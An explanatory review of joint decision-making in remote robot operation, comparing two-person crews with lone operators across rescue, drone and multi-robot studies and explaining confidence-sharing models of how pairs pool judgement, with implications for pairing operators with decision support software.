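# Deciding jointly with a machine in robot operation: how human-machine pairs compare with pairs of people

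## What does a robot operator have to decide, and what is a joint decision?

In teleoperation, a person called the operator drives a robot from a distance, using a screen and a set of controls. People use it where they cannot go safely or quickly themselves. *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) lists the Fukushima nuclear accident, the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, surgery and work in space as examples. In mine rescue, the operator's station has at least a joystick, a video feed, displays of sensor readings and an emergency stop, according to the review *Robots in mine search and rescue operations*.

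Besides steering, robot operators choose which robot to use, which controller to trust and whether to let the robot's own software drive. They usually make these choices alone. A joint decision is one that two decision makers make together. Psychologists have studied for years whether two people judge better than one. Robotics researchers have begun to ask the same about operators, and whether the second decision maker could be a machine.

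### Why driving at a distance is hard

Capy and colleagues note that most teleoperation systems give the operator only pictures and sound, often through a camera with a fixed or narrow view. Adding cameras gives the operator more work. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with two cameras, one fixed at its head and one on a steerable mount above its back. The system sends only one view at a time, so the operator has to choose between them while driving and searching.

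A robot operator is trying to build up what researchers call situation awareness. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues use a standard definition of the term as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In their field studies of rescue robots, operators spent most of their time building situation awareness. Rea and Seo (2022) point out in *Still Not Solved* that extra sensors do not always help, because a person can attend to only so much at once.

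Control delay is the time between an operator's command and the robot's response. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels another 7.5 centimetres if a stop command arrives 150 milliseconds late. With a five-second delay, which Capy and colleagues report from an imagined Earth-to-Moon scenario, it travels 2.5 metres. Delay also makes it harder for operators to tell what effect their commands have had. Someone who turns the stick and sees nothing happen may turn it further, and the robot then carries out both commands. The video adds its own lag. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on operating humanoid robots through stereo video, describes camera streaming latency as still "a major bottleneck".

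### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the work of the four robot teams, one of which Murphy led. The teams sent small tracked robots, most of them the size of a shoebox, into gaps in the rubble that were too narrow or too dangerous for people and dogs. People drove all the robots, which went 5 to 20 metres in, whereas a camera on a pole reached about two.

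Between 11 and 21 September the teams took robots out on eight shifts, used them on four and searched eight voids. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes and 44 seconds in each void. On one twelve-hour shift the team searched for 13 minutes and waited for most of the rest.

The operators had a poor view in those minutes. The video gave no sense of depth and showed nothing to the side, so robots jammed against obstacles just out of view. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Experienced operators kept adjusting the headlights even though they knew the camera's automatic correction cancelled the change; they said they were trying anything to see better. Jennifer Casper and Murphy published a separate analysis of the operators' work in 2003. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) draws on that analysis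 in attributing mistakes at the site to fatigue, lack of sleep and limited sensor information.

In one of those errors, a single view from a robot showed three sets of human remains, but numerous members of the rescue task force identified only one, despite watching it repeatedly at the site. Fire rescue staff in Florida noticed the others later, on videotape. This is only one image, but it is a reason for caution about second opinions in joint decisions, because several tired people looked at the same bad picture and missed the same things.

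Operators are still under pressure. In a more recent interview with Uncrewed Systems, Murphy said that a team must have its robot running within about 20 minutes or it will not be invited to the next disaster, and operators still work long days on little sleep.

### What there is to choose

The crews in New York also had to choose between robots. Once, a crane operator opened up a network of tunnels, and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes started again. The shoebox-sized robots had a top speed of 0.076 metres per second and ran on a cable. A larger model, the Solem, could reach 0.5 metres per second and was more likely to climb the uneven rubble, but it depended on a radio link. The searchers took the Solem. Inside the rubble its signal was intermittent for 1 minute and 40 seconds, then failed completely seven minutes into the run, as the robot was on its way back. The team pulled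 on the safety rope, but it broke, and they never recovered the robot. The choice is hard to fault, because the searchers knew how fast each robot was but could find out how the radio would behave in that void only by sending the robot in.

An operator with a fleet of robots has to choose which one to help. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) considers a farm where cheap robots drive between rows of crops and get stuck on fallen plants and weeds. One supervisor looks after all of them and can be overwhelmed by their requests. If the supervisor has to walk to each robot, the order of rescues matters, because each one changes the distance to all the other robots. Helping a robot by teleoperation from a desk does not change the effort needed to help the next.

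The choice of controller is less visible. A controller is the combination of inputs and software that turns the operator's actions into the robot's actions. Zaman and colleagues' robot, for instance, takes driving commands from either thumbsticks or the operator's steps on a treadmill. Two controllers can also look the same and differ only in their delay, so the operator has to drive with them to feel the difference.

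Finally, the operator may not need to drive at all, because many robots offer several levels of autonomy, from full manual control to full control by software. In one system that Chiou and colleagues describe, the operator can click on a point on a map and let the robot find its way there, or drive with a joypad. Handing control to the robot makes sense when the operator has to brief teammates or deal with another task. Chiou and colleagues call a system human-initiative if only the operator can switch levels. In mixed-initiative control, the software can switch them too.

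In 2019 the same researchers explained why people still drove most disaster and nuclear robots by hand. The sites are disordered and keep changing, and the work calls for human judgement on incomplete information, such as whether a victim is alive. Industries where mistakes have serious consequences also distrust autonomous systems. The robots at Fukushima had various autonomous functions, but the crews used pure teleoperation. The operator therefore has to judge both whether the software can drive and whether to rely on it in the current conditions, such as the amount of dust in the air.

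Each of these choices requires a forecast about equipment the operator cannot inspect. The operator has little time to decide and may never find out how the other option would have gone.

### From displaying information to recommending actions

A decision support system is software that offers the operator a judgement or recommendation, though the term used to cover software that did less. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes how these systems changed. From the 1970s to the 1990s they mostly collected and displayed information, for example to assign military housing or plan officer staffing, and people drew their own conclusions. In the 2000s designers began to build systems that recommended a decision, and machine learning has since produced systems that can also carry it out.

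Ji and colleagues' farm planner is a system of the recommending kind, and simple enough to follow through. For every route the supervisor could take, the planner computes a value:

Q = Σ e^(−λt) (r − μc)

The sum runs over the stops on the route. At each stop, r is the extra distance the robot there is expected to cover if the supervisor frees it, and c is the travel time to the next stop. The weight μ sets the value of the supervisor's time relative to the robots' work. The factor e^(−λt), where t is the arrival time, reduces the value of stops the supervisor reaches late. The best route is the one with the highest Q. Finding it exactly is intractable because r and c change as the robots move, so the planner holds both at their current values, solves that easier problem, recommends the next move and then recalculates. The recommendation depends on how well the software estimates r. If it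 misjudges which robots are likely to fail, it will send the supervisor to the wrong end of the field without showing that the estimate is uncertain.

### Who has the last word

The buyer of such a system still has to decide what happens when the operator disagrees with it. Four arrangements are possible, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

- The operator decides alone. There is no second answer to reconcile.
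- The machine advises and the person decides. This is the advice setting, in which, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it, the person may accept or override the recommendation. Cohen and colleagues give the example of face recognition at airports: the software reports a match or a mismatch, and a security agent approves or vetoes it.
- The person advises and the machine decides. Bhattacharyya, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Towards Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Robotics*, mention software that chooses between acting by itself and asking the operator for a demonstration, and software that chooses whether the operator or an automated controller gets to drive. The survey *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics* describes robots that request human guidance when uncertainty is high.
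- A joint decision rule turns the two answers into one. The designers fix the rule in advance, and neither partner always has the last word. Maximum confidence slating, which adopts the answer given with higher confidence, is the rule that the robot experiments use.

Suppose an operator leans slightly towards robot A, while the decision support system strongly favours robot B. An operator working alone chooses A. If the system only advises, the operator may choose either robot, depending on how they judge the recommendation. If the machine decides, the result depends on how much weight the software gives the operator's preference. Under maximum confidence slating, the pair chooses B because the system's confidence is higher, whatever the operator thinks of the machine.

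The advice setting is usually used when stakes are high, for legal and ethical reasons that Cohen and colleagues set out. But it is demanding, because the operator has to judge the machine's reliability as well as their own in the middle of the task. A right of veto also does little good if nobody has the time or attention to use it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of US military personnel who failed to veto a Patriot missile system's automated engagements, which killed British and American pilots. A joint decision rule takes that burden off the operator, because the designers have already decided how to weigh the two partners. However, the rule will sometimes commit operators to an answer they believe is wrong.

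### Two options and a confidence rating

Most experiments on joint decisions use a much simpler choice than the one the searchers faced in New York. The participant sees or tries two options and must pick one, which psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), each participant drove two identical-looking simulated robots for six seconds each, then said which had the shorter control delay. The researchers had set the delays, so they knew the right answer every time.

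With two options, guessing is right half the time, which gives a fixed baseline for comparison. If two partners disagree, exactly one of them is right, so a joint decision rule only has to determine whom to believe. With three options, they could disagree and both be wrong. As the Solem shows, the two-option format leaves out that real robots differ in size, speed, climbing ability and radio link all at once, and that the best choice may be only slightly better than the next.

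The two answers alone don't indicate whom to believe, so experimenters also ask for confidence, a decision maker's own estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues' participants rated theirs on a four-point scale. A machine can also attach a confidence score to its recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that it should, because people usually have no direct way of knowing whether a particular recommendation is right, and a score can guide them if it reliably tracks correctness. Confidence estimates that reliable are hard for both people and software to produce.

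Operators under heavy mental load were using their own judgement to accept or reject machine advice, and the field had no principled method for combining the two judgements. Work on human pairs had produced a candidate, maximum confidence slating. In 2024, Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied pairs of people choosing between robots, with the stated aim of informing later work on pairs of a person and a machine. In principle, the rule is easy to apply to such pairs because it needs only an answer and a confidence rating from each partner. But the original findings may not carry over, because they came from people with broadly similar senses and similar ways of being sure or unsure. An operator's "high confidence" need not mean the same thing as a piece of software's 0.9.

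## Does a second human operator help?

Many robots already have more than one operator. A Predator drone needs a crew of three, as Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010) note in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. A second person can help in two ways. Two people can divide the work, with one driving and the other watching the sensors, so each has less to do. They can also pool their judgements by both considering the same question, such as which robot to send in, and combining their answers.

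Anyone considering a machine partner needs to know whether a second operator helps by sharing the work or by adding a second judgement. Software that takes over the steering shares the work, whereas a decision support system that recommends a robot adds a second judgement. If crews search faster because a second person reads the sensors, that doesn't show that a second opinion would improve their choices. Most research on robot crews concerns shared work.

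### A driver and a sensor operator

*The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2013) is the most direct comparison of one operator with two. The researchers simulated a vehicle that is sent in before human responders to look for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. The real vehicle has a crew of two, and they wanted to know what the second person adds.

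Twenty-four students took part, 8 alone and 16 in pairs. A lone operator drove with the arrow keys of a laptop and used a mouse to work the sensors on a second monitor. In a pair, the driver had only the arrow keys, while the sensor operator had the mouse and also told the driver where to go. After 15 minutes of training and a practice mission, each lone operator or pair did two missions. One took place in a tunnel network with a single source of noxious gas, and the other in a school with three radiation sources and far more obstacles. A mission ended when they had located every hazard.

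The pairs finished both missions sooner (p = 0.02 in the tunnels, p = 0.004 in the school). With eight crews in each group, the reported t values of 2.75 and 3.43 correspond to differences of about 1.4 and 1.7 standard deviations. These effects are very large, but significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates. The researchers found no significant difference in collisions, in mistakes in following the instructions or in any of the five kinds of workload that participants rated afterwards. Members of pairs rated the system as more usable.

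The lack of a difference in collisions is weak evidence that a partner doesn't make driving safer. Crews averaged fewer than two collisions per mission, and the researchers could count only the obvious ones. With groups this small, a test will usually detect a difference only if it is at least around one and a half standard deviations. Matheson and colleagues also suggest that operators may drive as slowly as they need to stay safe, in which case any help from a partner would show up as higher speed.

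The gaze recordings suggest that lone operators lost time switching between the two screens. In the school, they switched about twice as often as both members of a pair combined. A pair could leave one person on each screen. Pairs that talked more tended to switch more, and pairs that switched more tended to have slower missions, so coordination may have used up some of the time saved.

Matheson and colleagues think extra training might remove the lone operators' disadvantage, because the usability questions were partly about how complex the system is and how hard it is to learn. If they are right, training one person for longer could be cheaper than paying two operators. A pair also costs more in labour per mission unless it finishes in half the time.

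The participants were students with no experience of the vehicle, but a study of experienced operators suggests the same conclusion. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), reservists from an elite engineering unit drove a simulated ground vehicle along a border fence at 7 kilometres per hour. In about an hour they met 100 events, such as obstacles, hazards on the fence and vehicle faults. Six people worked in pairs, with one driving and the other observing, and three did both jobs alone.

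| Measure | Two operators | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle | 4 s | 7 s |
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% |
| Time to identify a hazard on the fence | 3 s | 9 s |
| Hazards on the fence missed | 2% | 5% |

All the missed obstacles were pitfalls, which are harder to see than obstacles such as logs on the ground. When a lone operator missed one, the vehicle got stuck, which also lengthened the times. But in the two-person crews, the observer had to spot a hazard and tell the driver, who then had to stop. The vehicle travelled another two metres for every second spent passing on the warning, and it often stopped late.

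In both experiments the second person took over a separate job. Glynn and Henning (2000) tested a simpler simulated task that consisted only of manoeuvring. According to Matheson and colleagues, pairs completed the path faster than individuals and did less damage in collisions. The task had no sensors for a partner to take over, so the benefit was not limited to crews with a separate sensor job. But two people can also divide up steering, so the result doesn't show whether pooling their judgement helped. The idea of several people operating a robot together dates back at least to 2000, when Goldberg, Chen and colleagues published *Collaborative Teleoperation via the Internet*.

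### Rescue crews and the robot's picture

On a cabled rescue robot, the second person is often the tether manager, who handles the cable and helps the operator. Another teammate may help interpret the video. Burke and colleagues film such crews in the field and code each statement by speaker, listener, topic and purpose (such as reporting, planning or expressing doubt).

In Burke and colleagues' study of 28 robot operators, those who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the task were rated higher for situation awareness and found the victim more often. Burke and colleagues suggest that talking helps the operator build a mental model of the robot in the void and helps the crew build a shared mental model of the search. The effect could also run the other way, because an operator who understands what is on the screen has more to say about it. The comparison is also between operators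 who talked more and those who talked less, not between pairs and people working alone.

*Up from the Rubble*, Murphy and Burke's 2005 summary of lessons from three disasters and nine field exercises, makes the much bigger claim that two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim. This could mean 90% against 10% or 9% against 1%, which would justify very different staffing decisions. The figure also doesn't separate a partner's help with the cable and the route from their help in recognising a victim.

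Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, came closer to separating them. She studied 25 two-person teams of rescue personnel searching a rubble pile during training exercises in California and New Jersey, varying whether the teammates shared the robot's view and whether they were in the same place. Sharing the view predicted how many mannequins a team found, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and differences between the two sites make it harder to interpret.

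This is the closest any of the field studies comes to pooled judgement, because two people could examine the same picture. However, a partner who can see the video may simply do their own part of the job better. Burke found that the shared view had no effect on the teams' mental models or on how well they worked together, so a better shared understanding of the search doesn't obviously explain the result. The World Trade Center footage shows that extra viewers can all miss the same thing.

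### Sharing or dividing 24 robots

Two operators with a large fleet can either split the robots or share them all. Sharing lets whoever is free deal with the next robot that needs attention. It also means a second person may notice a victim the first one missed, which researchers call having a redundant observer. If each operator misses 20% of victims and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but the figure stays at 20% if they miss the same victims. Using a second observer this way is a form of pooled judgement, so these experiments could in principle have shown the value of pooling.

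Wang and colleagues had each of 30 pairs of people search a simulated office building with 24 robots and let them choose how to share control. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them and 7 combined the two approaches. The joint-control pairs found more victims than the pairs that split the robots (p = 0.012) and marked the victims' positions more accurately. However, they also missed more of the victims who appeared on a robot's camera (p = 0.001), whereas a second observer should reduce such misses.

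The robots may explain much of both results. Half the pairs had robots that planned their own routes, and the other half had to set the routes by hand. Eight of the 11 joint-control pairs had the self-navigating robots, compared with 3 of the 12 that split the fleet. Across all pairs, those with self-navigating robots found more victims (15.9 on average, against 12.3), marked them more accurately and missed more, which is the same pattern. An analysis that included both factors found an effect of team organisation on victims found per area explored (p = 0.042), so sharing may have helped somewhat. But the pairs chose their own arrangement, and those that chose to share may have been better at the task anyway.

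Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012), in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, avoided this problem by setting the arrangement themselves. Their 48 participants, mostly students, formed 24 pairs. In some pairs, each person had 12 robots and could not see the partner's video. In the others, both people could see and control all 24. The robots explored on their own while the operators watched for victims. When a victim appeared, an operator steered a robot back and marked the position on a map. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

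The two arrangements produced no significant difference in victims found, victims missed, marking errors or area explored. One possible reason the redundant observer did not measurably reduce misses is that two people with 24 small video feeds seldom look at the same one at the same time, so most victims still had only one chance of being noticed.

Operators who shared the robots reported less workload on average than those who divided them (p = 0.042), particularly less effort and frustration. When the researchers compared whole pairs, the clear difference was in the workload reported by the more heavily loaded partner, which was lower when the pair shared the robots (p = 0.012). Partners who shared robots also differed more in how many victims each found, so the stronger operator seems to have taken on more of the search. This is an advantage of sharing, but it comes from dividing the work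 more flexibly.

There are also signs that partners corrected each other. Pairs who shared the robots talked for about 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 for pairs who divided them, though the amount of talk varied greatly and some pairs never spoke. Among the sharing pairs, those who talked more made fewer marking errors. Sharing pairs also deleted more marks (8.3 against 6.0), but the difference was just short of significant, and some deletions only removed a duplicate mark for a victim both partners had marked.

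Gao and colleagues tested a software aid in the same experiment. After an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot, the software either suggested moving on or, in the enforced version, gave a warning and switched robots five seconds later. A third condition had no aid. Neither version changed the number of victims found overall. When the robots were divided between the two members of a pair, victims were marked on the map an average of 88 seconds after appearing on camera with suggestions, 103 with no aid and 129 with forced switching. The researchers think forced switching interrupted people, who then had to work out again where they were. Some participants found forced switching annoying.

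Pairs who shared the robots may have done slightly better with forced switching, but that result appeared only after the researchers dropped the first session, and it was not significant (p = 0.087). The aid was also crude, because it counted seconds and did not account for a robot's location. A robot near unexplored ground is worth more attention than one in a room the crew has already searched.

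### What the second person costs

The 24-robot experiments tested only pairs of people, so they can't show whether the second person was worth having. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs, nine of them married couples. Some crews used six robots to look for bombs in buildings. Others also had eight mine-sweeping robots and 65 mines to find outdoors.

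In 20 minutes, people working alone found an average of 28 mines. Pairs found an average of 15.25 per person, or 30.5 between them, so the second person added about two and a half mines. In the bombs-only task, a lone operator found 5 bombs and a pair about 7. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains to limits in the task. Five buildings leave little room for extra searchers, and once people had found the mines clustered around the entrances, the rest were harder to find. The second person might have added more in a bigger search area or one with more mines left to find.

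The pairs gained spare capacity. When they had both kinds of robot to run, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort and time pressure. An employer might well pay for that, since an operator with spare attention can cope when something goes wrong. Pairs tended to find more mines when one partner ran most of the mine-sweepers (the correlation was 0.89). On average, the partner who found more mines found 26 and the other found 4. Partners in the best pairs were therefore mostly examining different things.

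Porat and colleagues found that a second person can make performance worse when both people examine the same thing. Experienced drone operators used two drones to watch a building and report vehicles entering and leaving. Two-person teams and lone operators both missed 2% of departing vehicles. Teams missed 3% of arriving vehicles, and lone operators missed 4%. But the teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 15% of cases, compared with 5% for lone operators, and took 10 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 6. They described the work as calm to the point of boredom.

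Three operators with three drones missed about 1% of vehicles, compared with about 3% for one operator who had extra software tools. But the teams also reported duplicates in 25% of cases and needed 13 minutes to settle. With four drones, the lone operators were lost, and the teams of four talked constantly. Only five to eight people took part in each comparison, so the percentages are rough. Porat and colleagues conclude that teams generally do better, but that one operator seems to have the advantage when tasks are similar or the areas being watched overlap.

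That exception is directly relevant to pooled judgement, because overlap gives two people the chance to judge the same thing. However, it is not a strong argument against pooling, because the teams had no agreed way to combine two reports into one, and duplicate reports would be expected without one. Porat and colleagues recommend giving teams rules or tools for working together.

### Why this doesn't settle whether two people choose better

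A pair might find more victims than the average person working alone, yet do no better than its stronger member would have done alone. Psychologists who study groups call it an assembly bonus when discussion produces a better decision than the group's best member could have made. The corresponding term for any pair, including a person and a machine, is complementarity. This standard is demanding, but it makes sense for anyone who could instead give the controls to the better operator.

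Testing for complementarity requires a score for each partner working alone, as well as one for the pair. Neither Matheson and colleagues nor Whetten and colleagues could test for it, because each of their participants worked either alone or in a pair. To show that pooled judgement is responsible for a pair's advantage, both partners also have to answer the same question, without other tasks such as handling a cable or watching a second screen, and the researchers have to know the right answer. A choice between two robots with different control delays meets those conditions, and psychologists had already worked out much of the method using simpler judgements about what people see on a screen.

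## Why can two people judge better than one?

Two people can judge better together than either can alone if they make different mistakes and each has some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. The more certain partner is then usually right when they disagree. The benefit can disappear if one partner is much worse at the task, or if the same thing misleads both.

Much of the evidence comes from a simple visual task. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) used it to find out what two people have to tell each other for the pair to outperform its better member. The task is very unlike driving a robot, but it isolates pooled judgement, which the crew studies could not do.

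### Measuring how well someone sees

The two partners sit in the same room, each with their own screen. Two displays appear one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display shows six striped patches in a ring. In one of the two displays, one patch has slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately says which display contained that patch, then sees the partner's answer. If they disagree, they talk until they settle on a joint answer, and the screen then shows whether it was right.

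Some targets are much fainter than others. For each person, the researchers plot how often they choose the second display against the difference in contrast between the two displays. Someone who guesses produces a flat line at 50%. Someone with perfect sight would always choose the display with the target, producing a step from 0% to 100%. Real people produce an S-shaped curve in between. The slope of its steepest part is the person's sensitivity, s, so a steeper curve means better sight for this task.

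The theory treats what a person sees as the true difference in contrast plus random noise. The noise varies from one look to the next, and its typical size is σ. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to it:

s = 1 / (σ√(2π))

Someone with half as much noise has twice the sensitivity. Researchers can also measure a pair's sensitivity by drawing the same curve from its joint answers. If the pair is more sensitive than its better member, the result is called complementarity.

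### Four ways to combine two answers

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what partners might share. Each model gives the highest sensitivity a pair could reach if the partners shared only what that model assumes they share.

- Coin flip: (s₁ + s₂)/2. The partners share only their answers and settle disagreements at random, so the pair performs halfway between them.
- Better member: max(s₁, s₂). The partners share only their answers, but they learn from feedback who is more accurate and always follow that person.
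- Confidence sharing: (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The partners also tell each other how sure they are on each trial.
- Full signal sharing: √(s₁² + s₂²). Each partner reports what they saw and, separately, how noisy their sight is.

The following table applies these formulas to two pairs. In both, the better partner has a sensitivity of 1.

| Model | Partner with s = 0.8 | Partner with s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.90 | 0.65 |
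| Better member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence sharing | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Full signal sharing | 1.28 | 1.04 |

When two partners are nearly equally good, sharing confidence raises the pair's sensitivity 27% above the better partner's, almost as much as sharing everything would. When one partner is much weaker, sharing confidence leaves the pair's sensitivity 8% below the better partner's. The changes in accuracy are smaller. For a target that the better partner gets right 75% of the time, the first pair would be right about 80% of the time and the second about 73%.

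### Why a much weaker partner does harm

Confidence sharing fails in the second case because of how the model defines confidence. The model assumes that each person communicates x/σ, where x is their impression of the contrast difference and σ is the noise in their impressions. This value is positive if they favour the second display and negative if they favour the first. The pair adds the two values and goes by the sign of the total.

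Dividing by σ gives each partner's contribution a noise of 1. The total then has a noise of √(1 + 1), or √2, and a signal proportional to s₁ + s₂, which gives the formula (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The best way to average two measurements of unequal quality, however, is to weight each one by 1/σ², which the pair can do only if it knows the impression x and the noise σ separately. When the partners' sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the weaker partner has 3.3 times as much noise. Full signal sharing would give that partner's impression 9% of the weight of the other's, but confidence sharing gives it 30%, over three times too much.

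Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, illustrate the problem using the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. One umpire may have had a poor view of what looked like a large overstep, and the other a clear view of a foot just behind the line. Both might say they are fairly sure, and a listener couldn't tell from those words alone whether an umpire's confidence came from how far the foot seemed to be from the line or from a clear view of it.

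Setting (s₁ + s₂)/√2 equal to the stronger partner's sensitivity shows that the pair benefits only if the weaker partner has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of that sensitivity. This limit depends on the weaker partner failing to allow fully for their own weakness when reporting confidence. A partner who knew that they were often wrong could report low confidence even after a strong impression, and would then harm the pair's decisions less.

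### What real pairs did

Bahrami and colleagues tested the models in four experiments. In the first, 15 pairs saw identical displays, and the weaker partner in every pair was more than half as sensitive as the stronger. The pairs were more sensitive than their better members (p < 0.001). This result ruled out the coin flip and better member models, since under either one a pair can't outperform its better member. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the other two models, which make almost the same prediction when partners are similarly sensitive.

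The second experiment therefore made the partners unequal. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither. The 11 pairs benefited when both had noise or neither did, but showed no reliable benefit when only one did. When one partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than their better member. Full signal sharing predicts a benefit even then. The unequal pairs fell clearly short of that prediction, but their results were consistent with confidence sharing.

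The researchers also plotted each pair's benefit against how similar the partners were. If partners share their confidence, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope and an intercept of about 0.71. The fitted line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74. This is a good match for a theory with no adjustable parameters, but each pair contributed four points, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests. Bahrami and colleagues concede that partners might have shared information about both contrast and reliability and combined it badly. They think this is unlikely because they never heard a pair discuss the two separately.

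The last two experiments tested whether pairs need to talk and whether they need feedback. In one, 14 pairs could see each other's answers but not communicate anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one partner at random to decide for both. They learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out who was better, but these pairs did not beat their better member. In the other, 11 pairs talked as before but never learned whether they were right, and they still beat their better member (p = 0.022).

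That last result suggests that two operators could benefit from each other's judgement without a record of who had been right before. This is encouraging for teleoperation, where operators may never find out how the other robot would have done.

*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* later found a similar benefit in younger people. Pairs in the younger of its two age groups were 1.13 times as sensitive as their better member, and pairs in the older group were 1.25 times as sensitive. The confidence-sharing model predicts ratios of about 1.20 and 1.24, given how similar the partners were on average.

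### Taking the more confident answer

If pairs judge better because they share confidence, the partners may not need to meet. When they disagree, one contributes a positive confidence value and the other a negative one, so the total takes the sign of the value that is larger in magnitude. The pair therefore chooses the more confident partner's answer. Maximum confidence slating (MCS) would pick the same answer from two written ratings. Koriat (2012) proposed this rule in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* and tested it on people who never worked together.

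Koriat had 38 people do the contrast task alone and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. He then matched people of similar accuracy to form 19 virtual pairs. He rescaled the ratings to give everyone the same average and spread, because otherwise people who gave high ratings to almost everything would win most disagreements.

The more confident answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair and 66.98% for the other. Choosing the more confident answer beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, but the gain was small, about one extra right answer in every 50 choices. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy to 71.88%. Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

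Another of his experiments shows that a second answer from the same person helps, but less than an answer from someone else. People compared the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, then repeated the tasks a week later. On items that most people got right, the more confident of a person's two answers was right 2.68 percentage points more often than the less confident one. When the two answers came from different people, the difference was 6.62 points. A person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while two partners' answers were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

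Koriat's matched pairs were a favourable test for MCS, because the theory predicts the largest benefit when partners are equally good. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) applied MCS to 29 pairs of friends without matching their ability. MCS did better than the stronger partner alone only when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, and below that it did worse.

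The threshold is higher than the theoretical 41%, probably because people's confidence ratings are an imperfect guide to whether they are right. In Bang and colleagues' data, confidence and correctness were only weakly related. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, point out that the confidence-sharing model assumes both partners are good at judging their own certainty. They adjusted the difficulty so that each of their 32 participants was right about 71% of the time, and had them bet up to a pound on each answer. Pairs whose bets better separated right answers from wrong ones (higher metacognitive sensitivity) also made better joint decisions.

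The pairs of friends in Bang and colleagues' study also made joint decisions, so the researchers could compare the MCS rule with what the pairs did. When the weaker partner had more than 80% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the rule was as accurate as the pair. When the partners' sensitivities differed more, the pairs did better than the rule. They tended to side with the partner whose confidence was more informative. MCS can't do this because it compares confidence ratings without adjusting for how informative each partner's ratings are.

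Only 15 of the 29 pairs could talk. In the other 14, the person who made the final choice saw only the two ratings. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups and analysed them together. A person's freedom to discount a bad rating may therefore be what helped unequal pairs, whether or not they talked.

Rescaling the ratings made MCS slightly more accurate for similar partners and slightly less accurate for dissimilar ones. If a weaker partner gives lower ratings because they are right less often, giving both people the same average rating removes that information.

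### When the confident answer is wrong

MCS depends on confidence rising with accuracy, which doesn't happen for some questions. In Koriat's example, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong.

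He proposes that people can't check directly whether they are right. Instead, they call to mind a handful of clues, choose the answer most of the clues favour, and feel more confident the more the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so confidence rises with the number of other people who would give the same answer. For most questions the popular answer is right, so confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy.

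Koriat analysed comparisons of lines and shapes that included many items most people get wrong. On items that most people got right, taking the more confident member's answer (MCS) scored 85.87%, against 82.48% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, MCS scored 19.87%, against 26.60% for the better member and 25.16% for the worse one. Taking the *less* confident answer would have worked best on those items, scoring 31.89%.

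Nobody can follow that policy without knowing in advance which items are misleading. Whether MCS helps therefore depends on how common those items are. On Koriat's figures, the loss on a misleading item is about twice the gain on an ordinary one, so MCS would do worse than the better member if misleading items made up more than about a third of the choices.

One might hope that discussion would expose such mistakes. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 40 real pairs who judged which of two irregular lines was longer. They could look for as long as they liked and were told to try to persuade each other. Half the items were misleading. Discussion made the pairs more accurate on ordinary items and less accurate on misleading ones, and the effects cancelled out. Individuals were right 57.66% of the time and pairs 57.19%. A second experiment, in which another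 40 pairs answered geography questions such as whether Lima is west of Miami, gave the same pattern. (Lima is slightly to the east.)

Discussion also made people more confident, whether or not it improved their answers. When pairs in the first experiment settled on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. So an operator who feels more confident after consulting a colleague shouldn't take that as evidence that the choice is good.

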